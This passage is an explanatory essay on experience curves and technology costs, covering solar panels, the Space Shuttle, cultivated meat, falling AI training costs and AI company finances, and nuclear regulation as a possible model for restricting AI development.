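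Modest differences in the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative production, lead to large differences in cost. After ten doublings, when cumulative production is 1,024 times its initial level, a product with a 20% learning rate costs 11% of what it did at the start, while one with a 5% rate still costs 60%. A tenfold cost reduction requires about 1,300 times the initial cumulative production at a 20% rate, but about 30 trillion times at a 5% rate, which is unattainable in practice.

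A learning rate is the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time its cumulative production doubles. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) reports that most published rates lie between 5% and 40%, but that many technologies show no such decline and that the rates for minerals and fossil fuels are close to zero.

Solar panels are the standard example of a technology whose costs fell. According to Our World in Data, a panel cost $106 per watt in 1976 and 38 cents in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put the learning rate, the fall in cost with each doubling of cumulative production, at 23%, with production doubling about every two years. Cumulative production of wind turbines grew slightly faster in their data, but the learning rate was only 5%, so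 turbine costs fell by less than 4% a year while panel prices fell by 11%. Growth in output was clearly not enough by itself to make costs fall quickly. Solar panels also needed customers who would pay the early prices, first for satellites and remote equipment, and later in countries such as Germany that subsidised solar power.

### Why some costs fall faster than others

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, offer an explanation based on how the parts of a product depend on one another. In their model, a product consists of $n$ parts, each with its own cost, and changing one part forces changes in others. Engineers improve it by trial and error:

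1. They pick a part at random.
2. They identify the cluster of $d$ parts that a change would affect, counting the part itself.
3. They redesign the whole cluster, and each part in it gets a new, random cost.
4. If the cluster's total cost has fallen, they keep the new design. Otherwise they go back to the old one.

The symbol $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single part. The chance that a random redesign of that part costs less than $c$ is proportional to $c^{\gamma}$ when $c$ is small, so a higher $\gamma$ means that cheap versions are rarer. For a cluster of $d$ parts to become cheaper, the new costs have to be low together, and the chance of that is proportional to $c^{\gamma d}$. Each success removes some fraction of the remaining cost. If $t$ is the number of attempts and $K$ is a constant, the average cost therefore changes as

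$$\frac{dc}{dt} \approx -K c^{\gamma d + 1}$$

which gives $c \propto t^{-1/(\gamma d)}$ in the long run. If attempts keep pace with production, this is Wright's law with $\alpha = 1/(\gamma d)$.

Suppose $\gamma = 1$. A product whose parts are independent ($d = 1$) has a learning rate of 50%. The rate drops to 21% if each change affects three parts, and to 7% if each change affects ten. These rates don't depend on the total number of parts, so a product with thousands of parts can still become cheaper quickly if engineers can change them a few at a time.

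In real products some parts are more interconnected than others, so McNerney and colleagues replace $d$ with the design complexity $d^*$. An engineer may improve a part through several different clusters, and the smallest cluster offers the best chance of improvement. The hardest part to improve is the one whose smallest cluster is largest, and $d^*$ is the size of that cluster. The general result is $\alpha = 1/(\gamma d^*)$. As the other parts get cheaper, the hardest part makes up a growing share of the total cost, and the product then improves in rare jumps.

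The model cannot predict a new product's learning rate, because $d^*$ depends on how finely an engineer divides the design into parts, and $\gamma$ is hard to measure. But it may explain why the cost of solar panels fell so much. A panel is small and has few interacting parts, and a manufacturer can try a change on one production line and soon see whether it helped. A nuclear power station is large and has many interacting parts, and changes to it take longer to test. In some countries, construction costs rose as builders gained experience.

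### How well experience curves predict costs

In *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts on historical data for 53 technologies, using a simpler rule than Wright's law, in which costs fall by a steady percentage each year. Lafond and colleagues then tested Wright's law on 51 of those technologies. They made forecasts from past dates, estimating the trend from six years of data and projecting it up to twenty years ahead, and compared the results with what had happened. The errors were about as large as their statistical theory predicted. Wright's law did only slightly better than the simpler rule, even though its forecasts used the true figures for later production.

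In the simplest version of the theory, the expected squared error of a forecast (in logarithms) is

$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $K$ is now the typical size of the random yearly shocks, $\tau$ is the number of years ahead and $m$ is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from having estimated the trend wrongly, and it grows faster.

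These errors are large even for solar panels, a famous success with one of the longest records, at four decades. The paper's estimates, with its correction for shocks that carry over into the next year, give a central forecast that a panel will cost 30% of its starting price after ten years. The 95% range runs from 9% to 97%, so the forecast barely rules out a decade in which the price does not fall.

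The historical record also makes experience curves look more reliable than they are. Lafond and colleagues warn of a "strong sample bias" because they took their data from published studies of such curves, not from a representative set of products. They also began with technologies that had improved significantly and kept only those whose production was growing. A product that stayed expensive and sold badly leaves no long series of costs and sales to study. The tests therefore show how predictably costs fall when they do fall, but they help little in judging whether a new product's costs will fall at all.

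A good fit also doesn't prove that production causes the savings. If cumulative production rises by a steady percentage each year and costs fall by a steady percentage for unrelated reasons, a graph of one against the other is still a perfect experience curve. A government that buys large amounts of an expensive product to make it cheaper is relying on a causal link that these data can't confirm.

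### The Space Shuttle

NASA sold the Space Shuttle to Congress as a way to make spaceflight cheap. Its winged orbiter could land on a runway and fly again, unlike existing rockets, which fell into the sea after one flight. In 1972 NASA estimated that a flight would cost about $10.5 million (around $56 million in 2010 dollars). Its plans assumed close to 50 flights a year.

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, or about 4.5 times a year, and never more than nine times in any year. Roger Pielke and Radford Byerly calculated in *Nature* in 2011 that each flight had cost about $1.2 billion in 2010 dollars during the operational years, and about $1.5 billion with development included, more than twenty times the promised cost.

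Most of the Shuttle's costs were for staff and facilities that NASA had to pay for however often it flew. If $F$ is that fixed yearly cost, $n$ the number of flights in a year and $v$ the extra cost of one more flight, the average cost of a flight is

$$\frac{F}{n} + v$$

so a low flight rate makes every flight expensive. But this explains only part of the overrun. At $1.2 billion a flight and 4.5 flights a year, the programme cost about $5.4 billion a year. Even if NASA could have made 50 flights for the same money, each would have cost $108 million, roughly double the promise, and that leaves out the extra fuel tanks, since every flight threw one away.

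The Shuttle never reached its planned flight rate because an orbiter took too long to prepare. NASA had planned for 160 working hours between landing and the next launch, but the shortest gap between two launches of the same orbiter was 54 days. Technicians had to inspect more than 20,000 heat-resistant tiles, many with a unique shape, and for most of the programme they removed the main engines after each flight. The Shuttle also had fewer customers than planned, especially after the *Challenger* disaster of 1986, when the government took most commercial satellites off the Shuttle and the armed forces went back to ordinary rockets.

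The model of McNerney and colleagues fits this history fairly well. To make 50 flights a year plausible, NASA needed the Air Force's satellites, and the Air Force wanted a large cargo bay and an orbiter that could glide far to either side of its path. Meeting these demands required bigger wings and therefore more heat shielding, which added weight. Because the parts depended so heavily on one another, it was hard to introduce a cheaper version of any of them. Engineers also had few chances to try new versions. *Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight, and cumulative flights doubled fewer than two and a half times in the next 25 years. Every flight carried a crew, so NASA could not simply fly a risky improvement to test it.

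SpaceX's Falcon 9 shows that reusable rockets can be cheap. In 2018, Harry Jones of NASA put launch costs at $54,500 per kilogram for the Shuttle and $2,720 for the Falcon 9. The comparison overstates the Falcon 9's advantage because its figure is an advertised price divided by the most the rocket can lift when SpaceX doesn't recover it, and because the Shuttle also carried astronauts. In 2024, SpaceX launched its Falcon rockets 134 times, one fewer than the Shuttle's total.

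The Falcon 9 avoids the hardest part of the Shuttle's job, which was bringing a reusable vehicle back from orbit. SpaceX recovers only the first stage, which separates at around 2 kilometres a second, and discards the second. The Shuttle's orbiter returned at nearly 8 kilometres a second and had to shed about fifteen times as much energy per kilogram as heat. The Falcon 9's first stage also returns with nobody aboard, so SpaceX could lose several while learning to land them. And SpaceX created much of its own demand, since most of its recent launches have carried its own Starlink internet satellites. The Shuttle therefore failed because of its particular design and business plan, and an observer in 1990 who concluded that reuse doesn't pay would have been generalising from one badly chosen attempt.

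### Cultivated meat

To make cultivated meat, a company grows animal cells in a tank of warm liquid and then harvests them. The liquid contains sugar, amino acids and growth factors, which are proteins that signal cells to divide. In 2013 the Dutch scientist Mark Post presented a hamburger made this way that had cost about $300,000. Companies then promised that cultivated meat would soon match the price of ordinary meat.

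The chemical engineer David Humbird made the most influential case for doubt in 2021, in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, which the charitable funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned. He designed hypothetical large factories and estimated their costs. The cheaper design would produce raw cell mass for about $37 a kilogram and the other for about $51, excluding the cost of turning the cells into food and shipping it to shops. Humbird assumed that even a limited market would pay at most $25 a kilogram. Wholesale chicken costs less than $3 a kilogram.

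Cultivated meat is expensive partly because animal cells grow slowly and have no defence against infection. They divide about once a day, while some bacteria divide every half hour. In a day, a single bacterium could in principle have nearly 300 trillion descendants. A factory must therefore be almost as clean as one that makes injectable drugs. Larger tanks would spread the cost, but supplying oxygen and removing waste are harder in a large tank, and stirring faster can tear the cells apart. Humbird concluded that displacing much ordinary meat would require both cheap nutrients from plants and cells with a more efficient metabolism, and that even the two together would not be enough.

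Supporters of the industry replied with their own cost studies. CE Delft, a Dutch consultancy working for the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, estimated in 2021 that a factory could produce cultivated meat for $6.43 a kilogram by 2030. The estimate assumed much cheaper growth factors, denser and faster-growing cells, food-grade hygiene instead of pharmaceutical standards, and investors willing to wait a long time for returns. In 2024 Laura Pasitka and colleagues reported in *Nature Food* that they had grown chicken cells continuously at very high density in a liquid costing 63 cents a litre. They projected a cost of $6.20 a pound, or about $14 a kilogram, in a larger plant. This is the best reply to Humbird because it rests on measurements, but they came from small laboratory reactors, and the cost in a larger plant is a projection.

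Believer Meats, founded by one of Pasitka's co-authors, built a factory in North Carolina designed to make 12,000 tonnes a year. The company won American approval in 2025 but shut down that December, before it had sold any meaningful amount. Annual investment in the industry had already fallen from roughly $1.4 billion in 2021 to about $140 million in 2024, according to the Good Food Institute. In 2026 the surviving companies sell small quantities in a few countries, often as a delicacy or mixed with plant protein. Several American states have banned cultivated meat, but it is still expensive where it is legal, so the bans are not what keeps the price high.

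Cultivated meat may not get cheaper the way solar panels did, because its ingredients set a minimum cost. A kilogram of cells needs a certain amount of sugar and amino acids however skilled the manufacturer becomes, and factories already make both in bulk, so their prices may not fall much further. Wright's law, as usually written, includes no such minimum. The industry has made so little that its total output could easily double ten times, which under that law would cut costs by 89% at a 20% learning rate. Humbird essentially estimated the minimum, plus the cost of keeping the tanks sterile. If the estimate is roughly right, the underlying barrier is unsolved biology, and building more factories of the present kind would not remove it.

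### AI gets cheaper while the best AI gets more expensive

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI capability falls very quickly, but the cost of developing the best model available has risen for years, because developers spend the savings, and a good deal more, on building more capable models.

For the first of these, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score for each of 179 models. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share the same training method, so the comparison shows how much capability increases with extra computing when the method stays fixed. They credited the remaining improvement in the leading models to better methods, which gave a central estimate of a sixfold gain in efficiency each year.

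After three years, a developer would therefore need $1/6^3$, or 1/216, of the original computing to reach the same capability. Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. It also cites an older estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year. The table applies these rates to a training run that costs $100 million today.

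| Yearly gain from algorithms | Computing needed after three years | Cost after three years, with cheaper chips |
|---|---|---|
| None (the low end for Ho and colleagues) | All of it | $46 million |
| 3 times (older estimate) | 1/27 | $1.7 million |
| 6 times (central estimate) | 1/216 | $210,000 |

The range is very wide because estimates from the three Llama families differ greatly, reaching as high as fiftyfold a year. That rate can't last, since it would bring the cost of the $100 million run down to about $360. The estimate may also not apply equally to models of all sizes. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. If so, someone with a small budget gains less than the average gain. Still, rapid gains are not new. Hernandez and Brown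 (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match a landmark 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

Prices for customers have fallen too. In 2025, Ben Cottier and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the price of matching GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, on difficult science questions had been falling by a factor of about 40 a year.

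The best models, by contrast, have become more expensive to train. Cottier and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of chips and electricity for the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. Recently that growth seems to have slowed, at least at Anthropic. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. A few others may have taken more, but the figure does include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) passed on in *backslashN's Shortform*.

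A run of that size would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour for each H100 chip. A chip that achieves 40% of its peak speed performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, so $10^{26}$ operations take around 70 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023, so one such run would cost less than 2% of that quarter's total.

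Most of the rest of the money goes on serving customers and on experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how developers test many training methods on a smaller scale before they commit to a long run. It gives Grok 4 as a warning against skipping these tests. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but it wasn't markedly better than smaller rivals. Reinforcement learning has also raised capability without a better base model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models scored nearly the same at predicting text, while their score on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140. So the price of one training run is no longer a good measure of what a frontier model costs, because the research behind the model costs far more than the run.

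AI improves under conditions more like those of solar panels than those of the Shuttle. A laboratory can try thousands of small changes a year, and a failed experiment wastes only computing time. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing. AI's costs may still stop falling, but its developers don't have the problem that hurt the Shuttle most, which was having few chances to experiment.

Advanced AI could still be too expensive when it first arrives. Heavy users already run up large bills. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, which over a working year comes to about $600,000, as much as a very well-paid employee. If a system costs $k$ times as much as the people it could replace, and its running cost falls by a factor of $g$ each year, it becomes competitive after

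$$\frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years. A system that starts out a hundred times too expensive needs 2.6 years if costs fall sixfold a year and 4.2 years if they fall threefold. Unless the decline nearly stops, then, high running costs would delay advanced AI by a few years. Cultivated meat's supporters could have made the same calculation in 2013, of course. The difference is that AI's costs have a measured record of falling, and present chips are still far from the physical limits on the energy that computing needs.

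### Could the money run out first?

The decline in AI costs depends on research funded by investors who expect enormous sales. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, extrapolated from recent months, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

Growth has slowed since then. Anthropic's revenue rose by 141% from the first quarter to the second but by only 45% from the second to the third, according to *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026). *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had returned to an operating loss despite quarterly revenue of $17 billion. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for, according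 to *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic had a quarterly operating loss of $567 million and OpenAI had one of $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (2026). Anthropic's loss is about 3% of its revenue, while OpenAI's is larger than its revenue for a quarter. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November, but OpenAI has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion next year, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), so the $20 billion would last about six months.

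Without further growth, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could pay from sales for the computing it has promised to buy. Anthropic has commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about $108 billion a year, a third more than the company's current yearly revenue. OpenAI's commitments come to $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). That is around $180 billion a year, against revenue of $50 billion. Suppliers may agree to renegotiate, since they would be paid nothing if a customer went bankrupt.

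Trouble at either company would spread, because AI companies get much of their revenue from one another. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, reported in November that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to the news agency Xinhua. Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies, which buy many of those chips, were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and that the Bank of England had warned in late November that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that then spends the money on the chipmaker's products, so each firm's accounts look healthy as long as the others keep spending.

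The Bank's warning is a good reason to take the possibility of a collapse seriously, although the Bank did not predict one and its job is to worry about unlikely disasters. A failed funding round at OpenAI, or its rescue by a larger company, now seems quite possible. A general collapse would probably require customers across the whole industry to stop increasing their spending, and two months of flat sales at one company after a disappointing model are weak evidence that they have.

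### What a funding collapse would stop, and what it would leave

A collapse would stop most new data centres and the most expensive experiments. Companies would raise prices or ration the services they now sell at a loss, and some would close. Progress would slow but probably not stop. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability has been rising by 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better algorithms would add about 0.3 points a year (with a range of 0.1 to 0.5) even if the computing used for training stopped growing. On the central estimate, such a freeze would roughly halve the pace. A collapse would slow progress further, because researchers need computing and salaries to find better algorithms.

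Existing models would survive, because their weights are just files. Some developers publish theirs, and by Epoch AI's measure, the best of these open models was only six to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability in October 2026. Bankruptcy courts would sell failed companies' chips. Similarly, many firms that had laid fibre-optic cable went bankrupt after the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, and internet companies later used the cable cheaply. Chips are less durable than cable, which lasts for decades. Cloud companies typically write off servers after five or six years.

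New chips could also become much cheaper for the buyers who remained in a slump. Nvidia kept $65.3 billion of its $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue as profit, so it could halve its prices and still cover its present costs.

Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips already installed worldwide have the computing power of around 20 million H100s. At the same 40% of peak speed, 1% of that capacity could complete a training run of $10^{26}$ operations in about two weeks. So a government, a large technology company with other sources of profit, or the buyer of a failed laboratory could keep training models like most of this year's Claude models during a slump.

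Lack of money would hold back advanced AI only if it needs vastly more computing than today's models. A run a hundred times larger, $10^{28}$ operations, would occupy all 20 million chips for two weeks. Those chips belong to many owners in many places, so nobody could attempt the run without new construction. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, they would reduce the computing needed by a factor of a hundred in about two and a half years. At twofold a year, which is more plausible for an industry that has just lost most of its funding, the same reduction would take nearly seven years.

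## Safety rules and licensing: nuclear power and AI

Governments can stall a technology that works and has willing buyers. Nuclear power is the usual example. American utilities ordered dozens of reactors in the 1960s because they expected cheap electricity, but over the next two decades the cost of building one rose about tenfold and new orders stopped. Safety regulation made reactors more expensive, but studies disagree widely about how much, and the American industry had other serious problems in the same years. Many people still blame regulation for the stall, and some who worry about AI hope that regulation could hold it back in the same way.

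### How a rule becomes a cost

Safety rules often make a technology slower and more expensive to build, but they seldom forbid it outright, the way the American ban on supersonic flight over land did. For decades an American utility needed two licences for a reactor, issued by the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and then by its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The first, a construction permit, let the utility start building on the basis of an outline safety analysis. The second, an operating licence, came only when the plant was complete and let the utility sell electricity.

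Until then the plant earned nothing, and its owner paid interest on all the money already spent. If a utility spends $K$ evenly over $T$ years and borrows at an interest rate of $r$, then on opening day it owes

$$K\,\frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

At 10% interest, that is $1.30K$ after five years of building and $1.93K$ after twelve. Stretching the same work from five years to twelve raises the total cost by about half. Delay costs most at the end, when the owner has spent the full construction budget. If a finished plant that cost $5 billion waits a year for its licence, the owner owes another $500 million in interest.

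New rules can also force builders to redo their work. The Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) reports that the number of official guides to acceptable reactor design grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and that regulators often applied new requirements to plants already under construction. If a new rule requires a pipe to pass through a beam, an engineer can change the drawing before the beam is built, but once it is in place, someone has to cut or reinforce it, or redesign the piping, while other crews wait. A nuclear site can employ 5,000 construction workers. In a 1980 survey, workers reported losing 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to crowding and waiting for other crews, and almost 6 hours to redoing work.

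Higher costs lead to fewer orders, which give builders fewer chances to learn. Suppliers close their nuclear workshops, and experienced welders find other jobs. The experience curve implies that each cancelled plant makes the next one slightly more expensive than it would have been.

Regulators also have a personal reason to ask for more safety. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that the public blames officials who approve something that goes wrong, but gives them little credit for a success and doesn't blame them for refusing a good project. Suppose a project would bring $1 billion in benefits and carries a 1% chance of doing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so society gains if the official approves it. But an official who expects full blame for the harm and credit for only 1% of the benefit weighs $100 million of expected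 blame against $10 million of credit, and will refuse.

Officials who relax a safety rule can face a public backlash. In 1990, the NRC proposed to stop regulating materials that would expose a person to no more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, compared with the about 620 that the average American receives. At public meetings, people called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC suspended the policy.

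Some of the new rules were clearly justified. The Institute for Progress notes that designers had ignored earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor near the San Andreas fault, and that engineers had thought a meltdown almost impossible before a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down in 1979.

### Reactor costs before and after 1970

Most comparisons of reactor costs use data on 349 reactors in seven countries, which Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected for the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. These are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if each plant were built in one night. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) reports that, in 2010 dollars, American reactors cost about $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s and up to nearly $11,000 for plants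 completed after the Three Mile Island accident. Construction, which used to take 40 to 60 months, routinely took 150 to 200 by the late 1970s.

Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, used the same data to calculate learning rates, the percentage by which costs fall each time worldwide capacity doubles. The American rate was −94%, which means that costs in the United States nearly doubled each time worldwide capacity doubled.

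| Country | Learning rate before the reversal | Learning rate after it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23% | −94% |
| Germany | 28% | −82% |
| Japan | 35% | −56% |
| India | 7% | −54% |
| France | 34% | −28% |
| Canada | 27% | −23% |
| South Korea | Had not started building | 33% |

The trend reversed in the United States in the late 1960s and in the other countries a few years later. Lang estimates that if the early rates had continued, a reactor would have cost $433 per kilowatt in 2015 instead of about $4,000, even if the world had built no more reactors than it did. If construction had also kept accelerating, the cost would have been $216. By these estimates, the industry's lost experience from building fewer reactors at most doubled the cost, while the reversal raised it ninefold and needs another explanation.

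The early fall in costs may also be a poor guide to what later reactors could have cost. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016) that the data include demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s, many of them a small fraction of the size of later plants, and reactors that manufacturers sold in the mid-1960s at fixed prices and a heavy loss. This is a strong objection to Lang's $433, which is based on the assumption that a trend from those years could have lasted until 2015. It doesn't apply to the rise in costs after 1970, which Koomey and colleagues consider even steeper than the data show, because the data are overnight costs, which leave out interest.

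### How much of the rise came from regulation?

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most careful attempt to break down the rise in construction costs. Even within each of the four main American reactor designs, costs rose as more plants were built, and in three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. For one common design, 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Stricter rules and bad planning both increase the need for engineers and inspectors, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of regulation alone.

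Eash-Gates and colleagues then studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering directly with work on site, and about another 30% to research and development, mainly a new design that needed much thicker steel. The rest came from a fall in productivity that no rule directly required. Regulation probably influenced the new design and the falling productivity too, so its full share may be well above 30%. But the materials and labour for this building made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, so the Institute for Progress goes too far when it cites the 30% as regulation's minimum share of the increase for whole plants.

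*Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares two official cost estimates for reactors of the same size entering service in 1987. One is for a well-run project that cost $1.46 billion and took six years, and the other is for a typical project that cost $2.53 billion and took just over eight. In the paper's model, rework accounts for 48% of the gap (including interest) and low productivity on site for 30%. The regulator's share is 36% of the rework, or about 17% of the whole gap, but only because the authors assumed that the regulator was to blame for designs that were incomplete when building began. The two estimates are more informative than that split, because both projects faced the same regulator in the same period, yet the well-run one cost 42% less. A good builder could therefore avoid much of the expense under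 the existing rules.

The other explanations for the stall have little to do with safety. Koomey and Hultman (2011) point out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?* that American electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the early 1970s, then slowed to around 3%. Utilities like to have 15 to 20% more capacity than they need at peak demand. From 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41% more, so they had little reason to finish a reactor quickly or order another. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980. Some builders had started work with as little as 10% of the design complete. About 40% of American reactor cancellations came before 1979, and utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

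| Source | What it covers | What it attributes to regulation |
|---|---|---|
| A 1980 study that the Institute for Progress cites | American plants, late 1960s to mid-1970s | A 176% increase in cost |
| Pielke | Plants under construction at the time of the 1979 accident | Much of a 2.8-fold increase over earlier plants |
| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Containment buildings, 1976 to 2017 | About 30% of the increase directly, and possibly more indirectly |
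| Forsyth and colleagues | Gap between a typical and a well-run plant, 1987 | About 17% through rework, by assumption |
| Lang | Seven countries, 1954 to 2015 | No figure, though concern about safety is "a likely root-cause" |
| Koomey and Hultman | New American orders after 1979 | No figure, but other causes together mattered more than the accident |

AI Impacts attributes the entire tenfold rise in American costs to safety oversight, which is more than any of these studies supports.

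Other countries' experience suggests that frequent changes to the rules do more damage than strict rules. France's state utility built reactors in long series and saved improvements for the next series instead of changing plants under construction. Its costs still at least doubled, mainly when the country moved to new designs, and Koomey and colleagues argue that the official figures leave out €10 billion. South Korea settled on a single design in 1984 and built it repeatedly. Its costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for those begun in 1997. These figures come from the national utility, and nobody independent has audited them.

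China may be the best evidence that nuclear construction costs need not rise. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He et al., 2025) found that Chinese construction costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since, even though China adopted more advanced safety features after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Chinese builders typically finish a reactor in five to six years. The paper gives most of the credit to domestic suppliers, some of whose parts cost half as much as imports, and also mentions cheap state loans, so a country that copied only China's stable rules might save much less.

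Stable rules also don't help much if the design isn't ready. In the 1990s the NRC began offering a single licence for building and operating a plant, so that a utility would know the requirements before it started. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia used this process, but their new design was hard to build, and every departure from the approved plans needed further approval. The reactors cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion.

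Even under lighter regulation, few American utilities would probably have ordered new reactors in the early 1980s, because they already had too many power stations and faced very high interest rates. But changing requirements made the reactors already under construction much more expensive. By the time demand recovered, the industry had lost much of its skilled workforce and many of its suppliers.

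### Geoengineering and human challenge trials

Social disapproval can hold back a technology even where no law forbids it. AI Impacts studied two such cases alongside nuclear power, though the study's author calls some of the conclusions very speculative.

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles high into the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost only $1 billion to $10 billion. Climate scientists long treated the subject as taboo, and campaigners have stopped even small experiments. In 2021, for example, Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight in Sweden that would have released no particles. Researchers can't show that geoengineering is safe without experiments, yet opponents often object that nobody has shown this. The taboo weakened after the editor of a major climate journal broke it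 in 2006, and the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine instead of waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Researchers ran the first covid challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. The review boards that judge the ethics of medical research have the same incentives as nuclear regulators. A company that infected volunteers against the boards' wishes would also have lost its standing among doctors, which might have hurt it more than a fine.

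AI Impacts acknowledges an important weakness in its cases, since the people who decided might not have gained much by going ahead. Cleaner air benefits everyone who breathes it, but a utility can't charge them for it. Pfizer and Moderna could expect to sell about as many doses two months later. So it is unclear whether anyone turned down a trillion dollars or only a small fraction of that. The cases show that disapproval can stop people from providing large benefits to others, but they are much weaker evidence that it can stop people from making themselves rich.

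### Would the same restrictions work on AI?

Restrictions on nuclear power worked partly because nobody can build a reactor in secret. AI training is harder to spot, since a data centre training a model looks much like one updating a search engine. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would occupy about 32,000 H100 chips for three months. That cluster would be large and expensive, but it would contain only about one in 600 of the AI chips installed worldwide. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, in three years about 150 chips could produce the same capability in the same time. Inspectors might be able to monitor the largest runs, but over time more of the dangerous runs would be small.

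There were few reactor builders, and they needed a utility as a customer and a permit for the site. AI also has few leading developers, and most of them depend on chips from one designer, Nvidia. This makes AI easier to restrict than an industry with thousands of firms. But anyone can copy a model whose developer has published its weights, and the best open models trail the leading closed ones by only six or seven months in hacking ability. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison stress that AI is digital and hard to detect, that it has uses throughout the economy, and that private companies build much of it.

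The biggest difference between AI and all three of the AI Impacts cases is who benefits. Developers sell their models directly for many billions of dollars a year, and governments want AI for their armed forces. So the companies and governments that a restriction would have to hold back would lose a great deal from it, which was not true of Pfizer or most electric utilities.

Accidents gave opponents of nuclear power vivid examples. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all led governments to tighten rules or close plants. In medicine, the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, led to modern ethical review of research. AI has had no comparable disaster. Because a serious one could change public opinion within weeks, it is the development most likely to make AI easier to restrict. However, AI Impacts is unsure how far such events cause opposition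 and how far opponents simply cite them, and the nuclear industry was already in trouble before its first famous accident.

### The law in December 2026

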